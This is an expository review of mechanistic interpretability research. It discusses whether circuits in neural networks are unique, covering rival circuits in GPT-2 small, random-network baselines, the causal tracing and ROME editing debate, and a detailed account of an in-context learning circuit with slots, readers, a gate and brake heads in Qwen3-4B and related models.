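Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates, where every gate's value had to follow from the gates before it. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 explanations in total.

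A made-up circuit shows how this can happen. It has two neurons, P and Q, and its output is the smaller of their values.

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as "on" above 0.5, P detects at least one 1, Q detects at least one 0, and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. If a neuron counts as "on" only above 1.5, P detects two 1s, Q detects two 0s, and the output is 1 when neither neuron is on. Both algorithms give the correct output for every input, but they give the neurons different roles.

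Activation patching can decide between the two algorithms. Researchers can give the circuit the inputs 0 and 0 but set P to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. The output then rises to 2, so it is on, as the "both on" algorithm predicts. The "neither on" algorithm predicts that it would be off. Researchers call such a test an interchange intervention because it swaps in a value from another input to check whether the proposed algorithm predicts the result.

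Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to find places in the trained network where each could be running. Both algorithms passed every test, in a total of 159 different placements. So the stricter test rules out one of the two algorithms in the made-up circuit, but it did not identify a single algorithm or location in the trained network.

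Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that passed.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so testing candidate explanations on them rules out few. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models have far more inputs and tasks that could rule out candidates, but also far more possible circuits.

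### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in trained language models. Their main example was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their method gives every connection an adjustable gate. It trains the gates to keep accuracy high with few connections open, and to make the rest of the network fail at the task. Closed connections carry zero, so the circuit must do the task without them. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

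Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The components they use overlap more, at 64%, but each circuit uses roughly 70% of all components, so random choices would overlap by about 54%.

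Repeated searches found accurate circuits that had few connections in common. Twenty circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% shared only 11 connections, and together they used 7,382, more than a fifth of the model's connections. On tests of grammar and completing code documentation, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues argue that all of these circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike dormant backups. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because a circuit that works when the rest of the model is set to zero might reach the answer in a way the intact model doesn't use. Pruning can even find circuits that succeed on a nonsense task.

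Their smallest circuit is a possible example. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so it normally lowers the logit of any name it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If this is how the circuit works, it finds the answer by counting names, whereas the intact model relies mostly on the position of the repeated name.

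A set of parts can be indispensable for a behaviour as a whole but not for any one of the contexts that make it up, and the same three connections are an example. When the researchers removed them from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The three therefore seemed indispensable as a set when a circuit had to handle both orders of the two names, but the search succeeded without them when it had to handle only one order, whichever order it was.

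Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rival circuits should be common. They assume that the effects of a circuit's parts approximately add up. There are so many possible circuits that some of these sums must nearly coincide, and circuits with nearly equal sums give the same answers. But the argument weakens with each added prompt, because two circuits have to agree on all of them. The proof treats each component's output as one part, so GPT-2 small has 156 parts and $2^{156}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible circuits. If the margin on each prompt can fall into 100 distinguishable ranges, 24 prompts allow $100^{24} = 10^{48}$ combinations of results. That is more than the number of circuits, so a coincidence is no longer guaranteed. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

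### Different circuits or different samples of one

Different circuits found for the same behaviour might still be incomplete samples of one mechanism. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, repeated searches on words of similar frequency produced circuits that overlapped by only 38.5% in the largest model. But the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, and they included nearly all of the familiar induction mechanism. Of the connections selected for only one frequency band, 1% to 2% appeared in every repeat. Most of the variation therefore came from connections that a search could include or omit with little effect.

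A lenient test can hide the differences between circuits. If researchers keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the search selected, a circuit's accuracy can rise by as much as 85 percentage points. Two circuits may then pass the test largely because of connections that neither includes.

Mahale (2026) found less agreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which tested whether two competent analysts would reach compatible explanations for a regulator. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small's indirect object task, and just under half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections and agreed functionally hardly more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers. The circuits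 were not arbitrary, however, since among circuits of equal size, two analysts would disagree about the explanation 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

This result is weaker evidence against uniqueness than it seems, because Mahale's settings include different reference values and different measures of performance. Changing either one changes what a circuit has to explain, so the circuits should differ. Uniqueness fails only when several circuits explain the same thing. Chen and colleagues' pairs of circuits do, since they passed the same test on the same prompts.

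In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) also kept the test fixed, but searched within small groups of neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about who the main character is, which made the models prefer "Simba". In three models of one to two billion parameters, the same procedure changed the preferred answer on 28 of 32 such questions. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed it.

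Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4 nats, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was higher. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a small margin would be easy to overturn in several ways. If so, the apparent number of circuits depends partly on the model's confidence, which varies from prompt to prompt.

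### Explanations of random networks

A method's explanation of a trained network is weak evidence of how that network works if the method finds an equally good explanation in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, standard analyses found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper lists similar results for most kinds of interpretability method, including circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of features from a network's activations.

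The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer, with accuracy well above chance. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model gave significantly better accuracy than these copies. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

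A probe that succeeds on a random network may be detecting real information, because different words enter the network as different vectors and some of the information in those vectors survives random processing. Comparing trained and random networks separates what was already in the input from what the model computed. In Pythia-160M, for instance, place names carried information about latitude and longitude before the first layer, and the trained layers improved on this only slightly.

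*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the result with a suitable random alternative. If $B$ random networks produce $k$ explanations that score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

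$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real score, $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

Comparing with random neurons does not catch every mistake. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model whose removal lowered its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, with no sign of information specific to Paris.

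### Tracing facts and editing them

A dispute about factual knowledge in 2022 and 2023 showed that "where" can mean different things. Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers and measures

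$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, some activations restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

On average, restoring early to middle MLP layers had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues therefore edited weights in those layers to make models give new, false answers, and their editing method, ROME, worked well. This suggested that the edits worked because they changed the weights that stored the fact.

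Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this conclusion on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. If it were right, edits should work best in the layers where tracing had located each fact. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME also changed many facts that tracing had located outside the usual editing range.

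Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so its success at one layer is hardly evidence that the fact is stored there. An edit can replace information before it reaches the layers where tracing detects it, or override it afterwards. The finding also refutes the idea that causal tracing shows where to edit, but not its use as a measure of which activations carry a fact during a particular prompt. The researchers still call it a reasonable localisation method. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, tracing results predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor.

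Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the criticism from weights to activations. They worked out the best possible edit at a given location and found that such edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. Localised editing can still be useful. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people correcting AI agents to choose which parts of a model to edit. Editing those parts sometimes worked better than training the model to imitate the corrections, but none of the low-compute measurements tried could predict when it would.

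### Stricter tests and redundant circuits

One reply is that the tests were too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with an OR gate whose two parts, A and B, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. If researchers test each candidate circuit with everything else set to zero, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single circuit, because A and B are interchangeable.

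Forcing individual components to 1 shows which circuit is correct. If researchers force A to 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0 when $X = 0$. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that pass all of them.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Using a method called Edge Pruning, they found circuits for the indirect object task that overlapped by as little as 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name. The lowest overlap was 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, so part of the variation had come from the looser requirement. Equivalent sets of examples can also produce very different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit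 will remain stable when the examples change.

Stricter tests are unlikely to leave a single small circuit. In the model with A and B, the surviving answer contains both parts because both produce the behaviour. Redundant circuits may likewise all be real, in which case the mistake was to call any one of them the whole mechanism. The behaviour could then still be localised, but an explanation that includes every circuit may be too large to understand unless the circuits turn out to follow one rule. Chen and colleagues' twenty circuits together cover more than a fifth of GPT-2 small's connections, and further searches could add more.

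Context also makes the tests harder to design. In the toy model, forcing A to 1 works because A and B always do the same thing. If A produced the behaviour in some texts and B in others, researchers would have to try the right intervention in the right kind of text without knowing the combination in advance.

### The "one true decomposition"

Even if researchers agreed on a test, whether a task seemed to have one circuit of its own would depend partly on the size of the parts they divided the network into. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks across tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to the task but varied between examples.

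Some researchers hope to find a way of dividing a network that reflects its own structure. Sharkey and colleagues use the old metaphor of carving nature at its joints. Feature splitting is a problem for this goal. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder with more features, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones, and there is no principled way to decide which set is right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether a network has to have one correct decomposition. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step when explaining a reflex and as a whole mechanism of ion channels when explaining the neuron, and neither level is the real one. The paper recommends explanatory pluralism, which means judging a decomposition by how well it helps people to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and accepting that different purposes may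 need different decompositions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues formally that a circuit's interpretation can't be unique until someone fixes the level of abstraction, because any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself and changing the level produces others.

Pluralism answers only part of the challenge. Explanations at different levels can all be true, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same level and purpose, and these contradicted each other about which neuron did what. Someone who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. A pluralist can avoid choosing only if the aim is just prediction and control, and only while the rival explanations keep making the same predictions.

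A behaviour could be fully localised in more than one way, because several accounts could each cover every context and leave out nothing important. Suppose a block of a model contains two parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. "A and B each copy the input, and either is enough" is a full account. So is "this block copies the input", although this shorter account can't be used to predict what happens when someone disables only A. "A copies the input and produces the output" gives the right answer for every input, but it is not a full account at either level because it leaves out B.

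## A circuit for learning from examples in the prompt

Gao and Gao's 2026 study of labelled sentences is an unusually hard test of localisation because the prompt alone determines the right answer. An explanation of how a network learns from examples in the prompt must identify parts of the network that keep the same roles when the labels, the sentences and the right answer all change.

Earlier research had found pieces of the mechanism. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry a description of the task, such as "give the opposite". They scrambled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from unscrambled prompts to see whether the right answer became more likely. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function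 vector. Inserting it into prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The influential heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, had already proposed that label words gather information from their examples, which the model then uses to make its prediction. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) turned this idea into three steps. The model encodes each sentence, merges the encoding into the label that follows, then finds labels whose sentences resemble the new one and copies them. The paper also found other routes to the answer that run in parallel with these steps.

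Gao and Gao set out to show exactly what information each label token holds, which attention heads write and read that information, and what determines whether the model uses it.

### From the examples to the answer

In their prompts, an arrow separates each sentence from its label, and the model answers after a final arrow. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and they describe the role of each part of the circuit as follows.

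| Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 16 duplicate-token heads | 1–9 | Mark a label that has already occurred |
| About 20 writers | 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence into the label token after it |
| Pooling heads | 20–23 | Collect the repetition marks at the final arrow |
| 2 query heads | 22 and 23 | Write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow |
| About 90 readers | 21–29 | Attend to labels whose sentences have the same class as the new one, and copy them |
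| 24 brakes | 22–34 | Push against the most recent label |
| Copiers | 30–35 | Turn what the readers have collected into logits |

Suppose an example pairs a complaint about cold soup with the label "bar". The residual stream at "bar" holds the label from the start, and the writers add the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao call the result a slot, with the label as its value and the class as its key. When the model reaches the final arrow, the query heads add the class of the new sentence, which is also a complaint. The readers compare this class with the key in each slot and copy the value from each slot that matches, which makes "bar" more likely. A reader is in effect an induction head that matches on a class instead of a token.

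The slots therefore hold the pairings, and if the account is right, one description covers every choice of labels.

### Swapping labels and swapping sentences

Gao and Gao used two kinds of swap to separate the key from the value. In the first, they exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt and left the sentences unchanged, which lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats. Patching the label tokens' keys and values from the swapped prompt at every layer reproduced the whole change. This would happen even in a network with random weights, because the prompts differ only at those tokens, so matching their keys and values makes the rest of the computation match. The informative patches covered only some layers, or only keys or values. Patching only the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the change.

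In the second swap, they kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that a label which had followed a complaint now followed a compliment. With six examples in the prompt, this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. The eight readers with the sharpest attention show the contrast between the two swaps:

| What changed in the prompt | Effect of patching their values | Effect of patching their keys |
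|---|---|---|
| The labels | −2.16 nats | +0.56 nats |
| The sentence in one example | +0.10 nats | −0.55 nats |

As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by 0.08 nats, and no patch from the altered prompt changed it by more than 0.06. The slot may store other information about its sentence, but only the class had a noticeable effect on the answer.

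The evidence about which heads fill the slots is weaker. The top twenty writer heads together accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect, but none accounted for more than 5%. Ablating six named writer heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

Some classes never became keys, however many examples the prompt contained. For instance, the model could not learn labels that depended on the third letter of a word or on word parity. A simple linear classifier could not read either property at the arrow. When Gao and Gao wrote a class direction into the slots and the final position by hand, accuracy on the parity task rose from 50% to 71%. The readers can therefore use a key that the writers did not supply, and what a model can learn this way seems to depend on what it already represents about each sentence.

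### The gate and the attention sink

Most text contains no labelled examples, so heads that copied a label after every arrow would usually make the model's predictions worse. Gao and Gao found that label retrieval depends on whether any label has occurred twice. With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time. This rose to between 60% and 80% with two examples per class, and to 96% with six. The model could still retrieve a label that occurred only once if other labels in the prompt repeated, which suggests that retrieval depends on a signal about the whole prompt.

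To find the signal, Gao and Gao compared prompts that were identical except for two labels. The four labels were "foo", "bar", "bar" and "foo" in one version and "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz" in the other. A single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow, which they call the gate, separated the two versions perfectly on new prompts. The average position along this direction was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not. Ablating the sixteen duplicate-token heads moved the repeated-label prompts from +18.3 to −0.3, about half of the distance to −21, and the source of the other half is unknown.

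The gate works through the attention sink, the first position in the prompt, where readers put attention that they do not spend on slots. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so it needs somewhere to look when there is nothing to copy. Consider an imaginary reader with a score of 3 for the sink, 1 for each of two matching slots and 0 for each of two others. Its share of attention on the matching slots is

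$$\frac{2e^{1}}{2e^{1} + 2e^{0} + e^{3}} = \frac{5.4}{27.5} \approx 0.20,$$

and the sink takes 0.73. If the gate lowers the sink's score by 3.25, the matching slots' share rises to 0.66 and the sink's falls to 0.09, although the match between the new sentence and the slots has not changed. Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 in the three readers that Gao and Gao examined most closely. A random direction of the same size changed it by no more than 0.2.

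The sink is the readers' "do nothing" option, but its content has some effect. Qwen has no special token at the start of a text, so the first position holds the prompt's first word. Setting that position's value to zero in the reader layers worsened predictions by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and by almost nothing on the others. Replacing it with the value from another prompt worsened predictions by 1.50 nats.

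Gao and Gao trained a small model, with 3.4 million parameters, from scratch on a synthetic version of the task, and the results suggest why the gate exists. When copying a matching label always worked, the model developed slots and readers but no gate. Gao and Gao then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The model learned this version in four of five training runs, and it developed a gate in all four. In ordinary text, too, unrepeated labels are probably weak evidence that a prompt contains a consistent pairing.

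This is the kind of organising principle that Burnston asks for, since it predicts when the readers will copy. But only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect passed through the route in Gao and Gao's diagram. With the duplicate-token heads ablated, adding the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels left the margin 0.58 nats above its normal level. Removing that direction from the inputs to the twenty main readers' queries reduced this to 0.43. When the direction was added at double strength, the figures were 0.90 and 0.61.

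A follow-up run put the share at about half but did not find what carries the rest of the effect. Removing the direction from every head's queries in layers 23 to 35 reduced the effect no more than removing it from the twenty readers' queries alone. Removing it from the MLPs' inputs had no clearly greater effect than removing a random direction. The readers' queries might carry more than this method can remove, or many other heads might each respond weakly to the gate. The unexplained half matters because the gate helps determine whether the behaviour happens at all.

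### Predicting where the readers look

The softmax also yields a rule for how much attention a reader should pay to matching slots. Let $N$ be the number of slots and $n$ the number that match the new sentence. Setting the score of non-matching slots to 0 and that of matching ones to $L$, the reader's share of attention on matching slots is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + c},$$

where $c$ combines the sink with the rest of the prompt. The formula follows from the definition of attention, but it is an empirical question whether a head keeps the same $L$ and $c$ when the prompt changes. An imaginary reader with $e^L = 9$ and $c = 17$ would put 0.70 of its attention on the matching slots when twelve examples are split between two classes, and 0.40 when they are split among six.

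After fitting the constants on twelve-example prompts, Gao and Gao reproduced the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. Their account also passed a numerical test on a new kind of prompt, which few claims about attention heads have done. They predicted the shares for prompts with one example per class, which they had not used for fitting, and the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

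The rule failed on longer prompts. With eighteen examples, the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, against Gao and Gao's target of 0.07, and the rule predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads. The imaginary reader's share should rise from 0.70 to 0.76 with nine matching slots instead of six. Real readers instead spread a nearly fixed amount of attention over the matching slots, however many there were. Head 29.11, for example, put 0.18 of its attention on six matching slots and 0.19 on nine. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why these amounts stay nearly fixed.

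Function vectors also follow a simple rule whose constants depend on context. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a vector $v_i$ for each example by blocking the final token's attention to all the others. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum,

$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in their main model, Gemma-2 2B. One set of weights served a whole batch of prompts. But the weights changed substantially when the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, so an example's influence depends partly on its neighbours. The effect was clearest when some examples fitted two tasks, such as copying a word and changing its letters. The heads attended more to examples that fitted only one task, and they did so more strongly when examples could draw on earlier ones.

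The number of examples matters too. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a three-stage circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that a head's causal contribution grew by up to eight times between one example and ten. The circuit was already working before the models became accurate. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. A head can therefore keep the same role but contribute so little in short prompts that it looks unimportant.

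### Readers, brakes and the gain bound

The twenty heads whose joint ablation caused a drop of 0.74 nats were readers that Gao and Gao had chosen using a different set of prompts. Ablating the 24 brakes nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 nats when random heads were ablated.

The brakes resemble the negative heads in the indirect object circuit, and here they have an identifiable use. They counter the model's tendency to repeat the last label, which arises because readers attend more to recent slots. With the brakes active, reordering twelve examples doesn't change the average margin, but it still shifts the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

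Gao and Gao explain why no single reader matters much with a limit on how much one head can write, which they call the gain bound. If the heads' direct contributions produce a margin $M$, and no head can contribute more than $\beta$, then at least $\lceil M/\beta \rceil$ heads must take part. In Qwen, no head wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer's logit directly, so a 1.3-nat answer needs at least

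$$\left\lceil \frac{1.3}{0.2} \right\rceil = \lceil 6.5 \rceil = 7 \text{ heads}.$$

A head can go from adding 0.2 nats to subtracting 0.2, so as few as four heads could produce a 1.3-nat change between two prompts. But when the new sentence switched class, 14 heads supplied half of the change and 46 supplied 80%.

The bound rules out a single head that writes the whole answer, but it doesn't explain why there are ninety readers, because it applies only to what heads write directly to the logits, and most of that comes from the copiers. On prompts with an average margin of 0.68 nats, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 and attention in the readers' layers only 0.14. When Gao and Gao patched in twenty readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer, only about a third of the effect reached the logits directly. The rest passed through later heads and MLPs, which could in principle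 amplify a weak signal.

Ablating seventeen of the twenty main readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the remaining three readers' outputs by four recovered about half of the loss, but multiplying them by eight made matters worse. If low output were the only reason for having so many readers, amplifying the three should have recovered the whole loss, so the missing heads must supply something that the three lack. Gao and Gao do not explain why training spread the work across so many heads.

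Gao and Gao describe the readers and the brakes as populations, meaning components that matter as a set although no single one is necessary. A search that tests heads individually could easily miss such a population. When Gao and Gao ablated 288 of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. But jointly ablating the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

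Ablation can also miss groups of heads whose effects cancel out. In one of Wang's tests on number rules in Pythia-410M, ablating the heads that support the right answer, which Wang calls writers, lowered the margin by 0.25 nats. Ablating the cancellers, which oppose the right answer, raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together barely changed the margin, so a researcher who tested them as one set might have concluded that neither mattered. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect still missed nearly all of one group on each family of rules. On one family, the top twenty heads in each model included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers. On the other, they included 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers.

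Researchers can still localise a population of heads if they can identify what its members read and write. This description is less specific than a list of heads with separate functions, because it leaves out what each head contributes. The amplification test suggests that some heads contribute different things.

### How much the named heads explain

Gao and Gao tested the circuit by keeping the named heads and the late MLPs and replacing the output of every other head with a reference value, but only at the final arrow. The network ran normally at every earlier position, including the label tokens, so the slots were already filled. The test therefore shows whether the named heads can read the slots and produce the answer, but does not show whether the named writers are enough to fill them.

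The result depended heavily on the reference value. When it was each head's average output on natural text, the margin fell to between −0.79 and −0.88 nats whether Gao and Gao kept the 67 named heads, a random set of the same size or no heads at all. These averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the later layers stopped working properly. The researchers therefore switched to outputs from similar prompts with the same pair of labels.

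Even with this change, an early version was flawed because the replacement values often came from the same prompt with another pair of invented labels, so they carried helpful information about the answer. On one kind of label, the circuit appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 nats, but with properly matched prompts it fell short by 0.28 nats.

By then Gao and Gao had added twelve heads from further searches, for a total of 79. They report that this set keeps about 60% of the margin, with a range of 49% to 77% depending on the labels and on whether the replacement comes from one matched prompt or the average of many. Part of the remainder came from the first twenty layers, where 636 of 640 heads each changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Removing all the heads in these layers that were outside the set reduced the margin by 0.16 to 0.29 nats, so the circuit is missing a contribution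 that no short list of heads would supply.

### Why word labels need more heads

The circuit changed again when the labels had meanings of their own. Gao and Gao asked models to sort sentences about animals and food, using "animal" and "food" as the labels, then exchanged the two words so that they contradicted the sentences. In Qwen, the average margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones. Half the sum of the two measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words:

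$$R = \frac{5.40 + 0.35}{2} \approx 2.87, \qquad P = \frac{5.40 - 0.35}{2} \approx 2.52.$$

The meaning part, $P$, comes largely from outside the circuit, and MLPs contribute much of it. The circuit is supposed to explain the examples part, $R$, but the heads found with invented labels kept only about a quarter of $R$ in Qwen and slightly under half in the other two models.

A new search in Qwen found 110 more heads, bringing the total to 189 of the model's 1,152. With these heads alone, $R$ was 0.16 nats below its value in the intact model, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The largest of the added heads put 40% to 70% of their attention on slots with the right label. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", they attended in the same way but had little effect on the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that many heads can raise the logit of a familiar word like "animal", but few can do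 so for an arbitrary token.

The added heads do not seem to change roles between the two kinds of label, but which heads matter depends on what the model has to copy. A circuit found with invented labels would be seriously incomplete for ordinary words. A rule that predicts which heads matter for a new label would help, but so far Gao and Gao have had to search again for each kind of label.

### Whether a circuit can do too well

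Tested again on invented labels, the 189 heads produced a larger margin than the whole model. The table shows the average margins when the researchers kept different sets of heads and replaced the others with outputs from a matched prompt. The scores in brackets equal 1 for a perfect match with the intact model and fall when a circuit's margin is too large as well as when it is too small:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{circuit's margin} - \text{model's margin}|}{\text{model's margin}}.$$

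Li and colleagues penalise overshoot in the same way when they measure how well patched heads reproduce an effect.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.55 (1.00) | 1.14 (1.00) |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 (0.49) | 0.67 (0.59) |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 (−0.62) | 2.40 (−0.11) |
| No heads | −0.14 (−0.25) | 0.19 (0.17) |

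The 189-head circuit exceeds the model's margin by 0.89 and 1.26 nats. Since faithfulness depends on the absolute difference, it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit. Its margin is also further from the model's than the margin of a run with no heads.

That comparison is too harsh on the mechanism, because the 189 heads favour the right answer and the run without heads barely does so, if at all. The result supports the claim that these heads are enough to retrieve the label. Random sets of the same size lowered the margin by 0.64 and 0.98 nats. But an account based on these heads predicts more than twice the model's real margin, so it omits something that affects the margin.

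The missing parts of the circuit are probably more heads that restrain the answer. When Gao and Gao removed the remaining unnamed heads from layers 20 to 27, the margin rose by 0.40 nats on one kind of label and 0.99 on the other. Removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. The search for extra heads had improved the account of what supports the answer more than the account of what restrains it. A full localisation would have to include both, because the restraint affects how confident the model is and may determine the answer when the evidence in the prompt is nearly balanced.

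Gao and Gao describe the circuit as complete in this sense within the layers where the mechanism operates. They did not run the stricter test from "Interpretability in the Wild", which damages the circuit and the model in the same way. They also did not test whether individual readers become necessary once others are removed, so they do not claim that the set is minimal.

### Other models, sizes and tasks

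The main steps reappeared in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which other groups had trained on different data. Gao and Gao counted a step as replicated if the same intervention had a clear effect in the same direction and the control had little effect. They allowed the size of the effect to differ between models, and it varied by up to a factor of three. In all three models, the label tokens held separate keys and values, and both readers and opposing heads acted as populations.

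The details varied more. Qwen's two query heads had no equivalent in the other models, which spread that step over many heads. The gate was much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts where no label repeated, compared with 10% in Qwen. Ablating the duplicate-token heads shifted the gate signal in every model but affected the answer as predicted only in Qwen. A description of the algorithm therefore carries over between models better than a list of heads or a diagram of their connections.

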